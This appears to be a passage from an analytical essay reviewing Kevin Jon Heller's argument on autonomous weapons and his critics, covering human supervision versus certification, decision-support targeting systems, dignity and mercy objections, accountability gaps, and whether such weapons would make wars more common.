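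Heller may therefore be right that soldiers cannot get rid of their biases, but they might still learn to shoot fewer civilians. The Denver officers' reaction times suggested that they still associated Black men with danger, but they mostly decided correctly. Heller accepts that changing the circumstances in which people decide improves their decisions, but he says that militaries do not choose the circumstances of combat. That is only partly true. Commanders cannot decide where the enemy will appear, but they can often decide how long soldiers go without sleep, how many screens an operator watches and when the rules allow someone to fire.

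### Supervising the machine

Many critics would let armies use autonomous weapons only under "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes, who heads the campaign group Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Heller uses a strict version from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against such weapons. Under this version, the supervisor must be fully aware of the situation in the target area.

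Heller points out that the supervisor is also human and has most of the soldier's weaknesses, along with some new ones. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence. It affects experts as much as novices and teams as much as individuals, and warnings do not prevent it. It also gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Reminding people that the machine can fail may produce undertrust instead. One of Heller's examples of undertrust is the USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system. But the system had proved "glitchy", so his distrust was not obviously irrational.

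Divided attention is another problem. A supervisor who watches constantly becomes overloaded, and one who relaxes until the weapon picks a target must then concentrate intensely within moments, when mistakes are very likely. Heller expects faster weapons to make this worse and swarms to make control impossible, since nobody can follow dozens of weapons choosing targets at once. Schwarz and Renic agree that supervision does not solve every problem. They describe operators of Project Maven, an American targeting system, approving as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

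This argument is strong for swarms and missile defence, where there may be no time to think, but weaker for a single drone circling a depot for an hour. Heller shows that supervisors will often miss errors, but imperfect supervision can still be better than none. If a supervisor can only cancel attacks, trusting the weapon too much leaves its mistakes uncorrected, while trusting it too little mostly lets lawful targets escape. Those escapes can also lead to deaths, especially if the target is an incoming missile. But this is a different kind of failure from that of the *Vincennes*, whose crew could also launch attacks.

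### Certification before the battle

Heller prefers Cummings's meaningful human certification because it moves the human decision earlier, away from the noise and danger of combat. He expects that the people who choose the targets and approve the weapon will have time for deliberate Type 2 thinking, will be less tired and angry, and can check how the weapon performed on earlier missions.

Heller concedes that this will reduce bias but not eliminate it, and some of his examples suggest the reduction may be modest. The naval officers in Perrin's study were in no physical danger and had eighteen minutes per simulation, not a fraction of a second. To illustrate the neglect of base rates, Heller borrows a hypothetical about an air commander hunting three officials in a white Jeep with a black roof. The commander sends a drone after a matching vehicle without asking how many cars in the area look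 like that, and the vehicle turns out to be carrying civilians. The commander's error is in choosing a target before launch, a decision that certification leaves to people.

Programmers have biases too. Bo points out that people select and label the data a system learns from, so their assumptions end up in the weapon. A commander who activates a weapon during a battle may also be as frightened and short of sleep as the soldiers nearby. Certification works best for planned missions, but staff and lawyers can also take their time when those missions use ordinary weapons, so much of the benefit Heller describes comes from deciding early, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

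The choice between control and certification is also less stark than Heller makes it. Heather Roff, who developed the idea of meaningful human control with Moyes, writes in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that it has always meant rules and processes, never a hand on the trigger. Wood (2026) likewise argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon they cannot recall, provided they limit its targets and operations before launch. He compares it to a thermostat, which remains under its owner's control even if it lowers the temperature while a visitor is there and the visitor falls ill from the cold. The owner should have thought of the visitor. But the owner's control does not protect the visitor from the cold, and civilians who arrive after a launch are in a similar position.

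Certification could count as a form of meaningful human control, as Roff and Wood understand the term. People still disagree about how specific the human decision must be. Moyes wanted control over individual attacks, with limits on where and for how long a weapon operates. Cummings's proposal, as Heller describes it, lets people approve a whole class of targets.

### People and machines together

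Bo objects that armies mostly use people and machines together, and she cites recent state policies that treat such teams as the "default approach". Many of these machines are decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or supplies analysis to the people who decide on attacks. Her main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to generate targets. A source told the magazine *+972* that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. The source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. Bo concludes that the potential for error is even greater with such systems than with autonomous weapons, because they produce targets so quickly and on such a large scale.

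Heller agrees that armies' use of such teams needs study and that Lavender and Gospel are concerning. But he says some states, especially poorer ones, will use autonomous weapons to replace soldiers directly, and gives Ukraine as an example. The report he cites describes a drone that flew itself to a man after locking onto him, which does not show that the drone chose its target. He is more persuasive when he says that software could also help soldiers identify targets more accurately, and that only evidence can show whether it does.

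He adds that automation bias is harmful only when the machine's recommendations are wrong. When they are right, the danger is that people will ignore them. So "we want humans in the loop if we cannot trust autonomous weapons", and out of it if we can. But most systems will be right about some targets and wrong about others, and the operator does not know which are which. A human check is worthwhile if it catches more harmful errors than it introduces. Twenty seconds spent confirming that someone is male will catch very few. That is a fault in how the army organised the check, and we can infer little from it about what a careful analyst could do with an hour.

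Governments have not settled how much checking to require. Wood reports that by 2025 the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The American directive of 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires that trained operators be able to understand the weapon, see its status and switch its functions on and off. But the directive permits autonomous weapons, so it does not require a person to approve each target. Roff argued in 2016 that the American formula and meaningful human control mean much the same thing. Under either, a government could adopt something close to the certification Heller favours.

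## If machines obeyed the law better than soldiers, which objections would remain?

Even if a weapon met Heller's comparative standard, some critics would say killing by machine is wrong in itself. Others would worry about the loss of mercy, who answers for mistakes, and governments going to war more readily.

### Should only a human kill?

Christof Heyns thought a machine "without morality or mortality" could not do justice to the gravity of using force. He wanted a person to make a fresh decision about each use of force, even if the machine was more accurate. Heller replies that this objection treats the weapon as though it made decisions. In his view, the weapon applies targeting rules that people gave it, so whoever chose the kinds of people and objects it may attack has decided to kill.

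That answers the charge that nobody decides, but not Heyns's demand for a fresh decision each time. A programmer who lists a certain uniform as a target has not considered any particular man wearing it. In discussing intent, the ICRC similarly points out that whoever activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Heller responds that some accepted weapons already work this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, which entered service in the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine it detected. Infantry also shoot at places where the enemy might be, to make him reveal himself.

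Schwarz and Renic reject the comparison because the weapons that worry critics will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They add that even a soldier who fires at an unseen enemy understands what killing a person means. Heller could answer that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon understands this too. But his naval examples don't fully support his argument. Civilians rarely travel by submarine, so someone can accept a torpedo that chooses which submarine to attack and still reject a drone that chooses which people to attack in a town.

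The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer object that armies would escape the moral burden of killing, because no soldier would bear it psychologically. Heller says that soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and that those who kill from far away may feel little afterwards. He cites studies that found less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. He suggests that the person who programs or activates an autonomous weapon could feel the burden instead. His own evidence makes that doubtful, because if distance eases the burden, someone who never sees the target will probably feel it even less.

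Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that honour in war requires people to risk sacrifice, which is impossible if no person takes part. Ozlem Ulgen adds that a state that replaces its soldiers with machines places the soldiers' dignity above that of the people it kills. Heller answers that these objections would also apply to snipers and high-altitude bombing. He invokes the philosopher Bradley Strawser's principle that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks, even for a good cause. This is the strongest of his four replies, and Schwarz and Renic do not contest it. They say that few opponents of autonomous weapons, if any, think a killer must always risk his own life.

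The last objection concerns the victim's dignity. Rosert and Sauer write that the machine reduces its victim to a "data point". Heller replies that the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet does not see individuals either. In "signature strikes", drone operators kill unidentified men for behaviour that fits a pattern. Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that the threat of drones causes people more suffering than the threat of soldiers, but those drones had human pilots, so autonomy cannot explain the difference. Someone under bombardment cannot tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Some victims might prefer a machine, since it would not kill them out of racial or religious hatred.

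### Are the older weapons acceptable?

Heller's comparisons work only if the older weapons are acceptable, and a critic may say that those weapons are wrong too. Ulgen comes close to saying this when arguing that, without face-to-face killing, some people count for more than others. Heller says that states have used the weapons in his comparisons for decades "without significant ethical objection", but signature strikes have drawn heavy criticism.

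To be consistent, anyone who rejects autonomous weapons because the killer takes no risk or doesn't see the victim's face must also reject much of modern warfare. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". They argue that if a state may send soldiers, it can send machines instead without disrespect, provided it expects the machines to kill fewer civilians than the soldiers would.

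The philosopher Maciek Zając (2024) goes further, arguing that objections not based on the laws of war should use criteria that apply to every kind of weapon. He adds that they should appeal to values as widely shared as national defence, because countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan would have to give up protection to satisfy them. The demand for consistency is fair, but human dignity is also a widely shared value, and a weapon that takes over a new task can raise questions that earlier weapons did not.

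Heller's deeper complaint is that the deontological objections would stand even if machines killed fewer civilians. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus imagines a technologically perfect robot that fully obeys the laws of war, and says one could still oppose it. In a 2016 article, Sparrow called autonomous weapons evil in themselves, but granted that if they killed fewer noncombatants than human troops, there would be "a strong consequentialist case for their deployment". In his 2025 reply, Heller assumes that such evidence would change Sparrow's mind. Sparrow's concession doesn't establish that, because he could accept that the consequentialist case is strong and still think the objections outweigh it.

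Leveringhaus may also be less absolute than Heller suggests. In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) cite the same article by Leveringhaus as an application of threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule may be broken when keeping it would do enough harm. For example, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write that if machines could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, that might outweigh the objection that machines do not act for the right reasons. Leveringhaus and Sparrow may therefore differ mainly over how many lives machines would have to save to justify using them.

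### Mercy and the soldier at Anzio

Some critics say that soldiers must be human because only humans feel compassion. One version of the argument is that the law itself requires compassion. Heller rejects this version because no rule obliges a soldier to spare an enemy he may lawfully kill.

Human Rights Watch calls compassion a key safeguard for civilians. Heller replies that compassion cannot help when a soldier mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and that people at war often kill civilians on purpose. In 2023 the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killings, listed twenty conflicts in which people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Critics answer that a soldier can at least refuse an order to join in. Heller thinks programmers could also stop a machine from carrying out such an order, with a rule against attacking anyone it identifies as a civilian. Arkin proposed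 requiring two keys to override such rules.

Requiring two keys might stop a rogue officer, but not a government that wants a massacre, since it controls both keys and can order weapons without the lock. A massacre by soldiers needs many willing people, whereas one by machines might need very few. Zając points out that tyrants and terrorists already ignore the law, so a ban would do little to stop them. Even if a ban would not work, the machines would be no less dangerous in a tyrant's hands.

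The argument about enemy soldiers is different, because killing them is usually lawful. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. They spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed to their fire. After some debate, they decided to scare him away. Their sergeant was annoyed and said they should have killed the man, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

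Walzer admires the soldiers' decision, while Heller thinks the sergeant had a point. Heller writes that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. But the German may just as well have deserted, so this speculation settles nothing. Heller argues more persuasively that an army whose soldiers regularly spared the enemy would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country. Yet he also dismisses mercy as rare, citing figures from Vietnam that 90% of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. If mercy is that rare, it is unlikely to make an army lose a war.

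### Could better obedience mean more deaths?

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow IHL better than people do. They object that the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never obliges them to. Soldiers often use that permission selectively. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, George Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks everyone who matches its target profile could bring the maximum lawful force against every legitimate target, which would defeat the law's humanitarian purpose.

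In an invented example, soldiers could lawfully attack 100 enemy combatants. They kill 90, spare 10, and wrongly kill 10 civilians. In the same situation, machines kill all 100 combatants and 5 civilians. The machines obey the law better and kill half as many civilians, but they kill 105 people in total instead of 100.

Heller would probably answer that the ten spared combatants could have gone on fighting and killing. But the example shows that his argument assumes obeying IHL is the best way to reduce suffering. He acknowledges in 2025 that this is "not self-evident", because IHL authorises as much violence as it restrains. He defends obeying it as the least bad method available short of renouncing war.

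Shany and Shereshevsky also value choice for its own sake. They argue that when a machine replaces the soldier, neither side can hope for a last-minute change of heart, and that this hope is part of human dignity. This argument is less convincing, because a bomb in flight offers no such hope either, and commanders still choose whether, where and against whom to launch an autonomous weapon. Commanders could even have it programmed to spare unarmed soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that such programming would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan it. They also accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could override their objection.

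### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Critics warn of accountability gaps, in which an unlawful killing occurs but no court can hold anyone criminally responsible. A weapon cannot intend a crime, and punishing it would be pointless. But Heller points out that the people who use it can be guilty. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime, just as if he had used a rifle. So does someone who activates the weapon knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to result, and under customary law, knowing that one might result is sometimes enough.

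Another worry is that programmers, officers, manufacturers and officials will blame one another. Heller thinks having many contributors could make a conviction easier, because only one of them needs to have known of the danger. He imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police. The military officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting.

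The programmer in this example may not be an accomplice, because an accomplice normally has to assist someone else's crime, and the officer, who made an honest mistake, committed none. It is also possible that the programmer knows about the flaw but not that police are nearby, while the officer knows about the police but not the flaw. In that case, neither might know enough to be guilty, even though together they know enough to prevent the deaths.

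Heller accepts that there is an accountability gap when nobody foresaw a machine's error, but says that honest human mistakes leave the same gap. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if he was grossly negligent. Heller's main concern is whether machines will make such errors more often than soldiers. Simpson and Müller likewise argue, against Sparrow, that some malfunctions in robots' use of lethal force could be permissible.

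A court can examine whether a soldier who attacked an ambulance really thought it was a tank, and can convict him if he is lying. When a machine makes the same mistake, there may be no belief to examine. Machines would also not murder out of anger, a crime for which courts can punish soldiers. Unlawful killings could therefore become rarer while a larger share of them went unpunished. That would be an improvement by Heller's measure, which counts cases.

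Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A weapon's operator is a subordinate, though the weapon is not, so the usual rules apply if the operator commits a crime with it. If the operator made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable because there was no crime. The case is harder when somebody committed a crime but nobody can tell who. Heller cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Orić* case, which established that prosecutors need not identify the culprits if they can show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

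Civilian superiors, such as the managers of a contractor's programmers, can be guilty too, but prosecutors must show that these superiors knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. For a military commander, it is enough to show that he should have known. Heller concludes that command responsibility leaves a gap specific to autonomous weapons only if investigators cannot identify the culprit and the culprit's group has no military or civilian superior.

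Bo agrees that the law already lets many mistakes go unpunished, but she doesn't accept that this is inevitable. She blames laws that focus mainly on intended harm, a lack of political will, and the belief that some mistakes are unavoidable. Targeting also involves many people, who can each tell themselves someone else was at fault, and AI adds more people to the process. Bo expects criminal law to pay more attention to failures of supervision and foreseeable risks. She warns against simply blaming whoever is closest to the machine. In some aviation cases, pilots continued to take the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

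When Bo wrote, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI-enabled targeting system, so nobody knows how courts will respond. She also admits that it may be impossible to prove who caused the deaths if nobody can explain what a system did. Her argument makes Heller's comparison less reassuring, because an accountability gap no larger than today's may still be too large. It does not refute his argument, since lawmakers could adopt stricter rules for soldiers and operators alike. Heller does not discuss accountability in his 2025 reply.

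### Would wars become more common?

Heller is most persuaded by the objection that autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start, because voters would see fewer of their own soldiers and fewer foreign civilians die. He cites experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries, which found that people supported military action less when more foreign civilians died, even when the civilians belonged to a different religion.

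Heller still doubts that this justifies a ban. A ban would keep soldiers in danger to discourage their leaders from going to war, and if that failed, the soldiers would suffer for it. It would also bind countries defending themselves, such as Ukraine. The same reasoning would also apply to bombers, drones and long-range rockets, which states will not give up.

The comparison with older weapons is weaker here than for the deontological objections, because the size of the effect matters. Previous inventions made some soldiers safer, but an army of machines could remove nearly all soldiers from danger. Heller judges weapons by their consequences, so he also has to count any additional wars. A weapon could meet the comparative standard in every battle and still increase total civilian deaths. For example, if machines cut civilian deaths in each war by 30% but made wars 50% more common, the total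 would rise by 5%.

Nobody knows how many more wars autonomous weapons would cause, and the increase may be small. Zając argues that countries sensitive to casualties have other reasons to avoid war, while countries that do not mind casualties would behave as before. Zając also thinks aggression should worry us more than the number of wars, since autonomous weapons could help victims of aggression fight back. Heller takes the danger of more wars more seriously. In the dilemma that closes his article, he calls it "even more right" to end war than to make it humane. Yet in 2025 he says he would favour autonomous weapons if they complied with IHL better than soldiers, and he does not return to this danger.

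### Is the comparison the right question?

Schwarz and Renic think it is a mistake to compare soldiers with machines. They argue that killing has moral meaning only for people, and that the laws of war were designed for fallible beings who can understand what they are doing. Measuring soldiers and machines by the same standard of effectiveness treats war as an engineering problem. This view does not require an ideal soldier, because even a deeply flawed one can grasp that another person is about to die. Schwarz and Renic also warn that misconduct becomes more likely when people surrender their judgment to systematic, anonymous processes of violence.

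Heller argues that opponents of autonomous weapons who reject the comparison with soldiers altogether must oppose the weapons even where soldiers would kill more civilians. Those who merely doubt that machines will do better, he argues, should be ready to change their minds. But Shany and Shereshevsky hold a position in between. They think human choice matters in itself, but that saving enough lives can outweigh it.

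At the end of his reply, Heller says that his position, unlike his critics', is at least falsifiable. This is an unfair complaint to make about a moral claim. Casualty figures could not prove or disprove that a person ought to make each decision to kill, nor could they prove that casualties should settle the question, a premise on which Heller's own position depends. People instead test moral claims by asking whether those who hold them apply them consistently and accept what follows in hard cases, as Heller himself does when he asks critics about torpedoes and bombers.

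Heller's critics also make factual claims that evidence could refute. Schwarz and Renic say that war fought with autonomous weapons is likely to be less humane, and they call it an open question whether the technology will overcome its present limits. Heller's own prediction is harder to refute than he suggests. He says that machines will "one day" comply with the law better than soldiers, but he sets no date, so no failure so far can prove him wrong. A prediction that a particular weapon will outperform soldiers at a particular task by 2035 would be falsifiable.

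Heller does have one fair complaint, which is that Schwarz and Renic never say what they would recommend if autonomous weapons turned out to save lives. They argue both that the weapons would make war worse and that machines should not make these decisions however well they perform.
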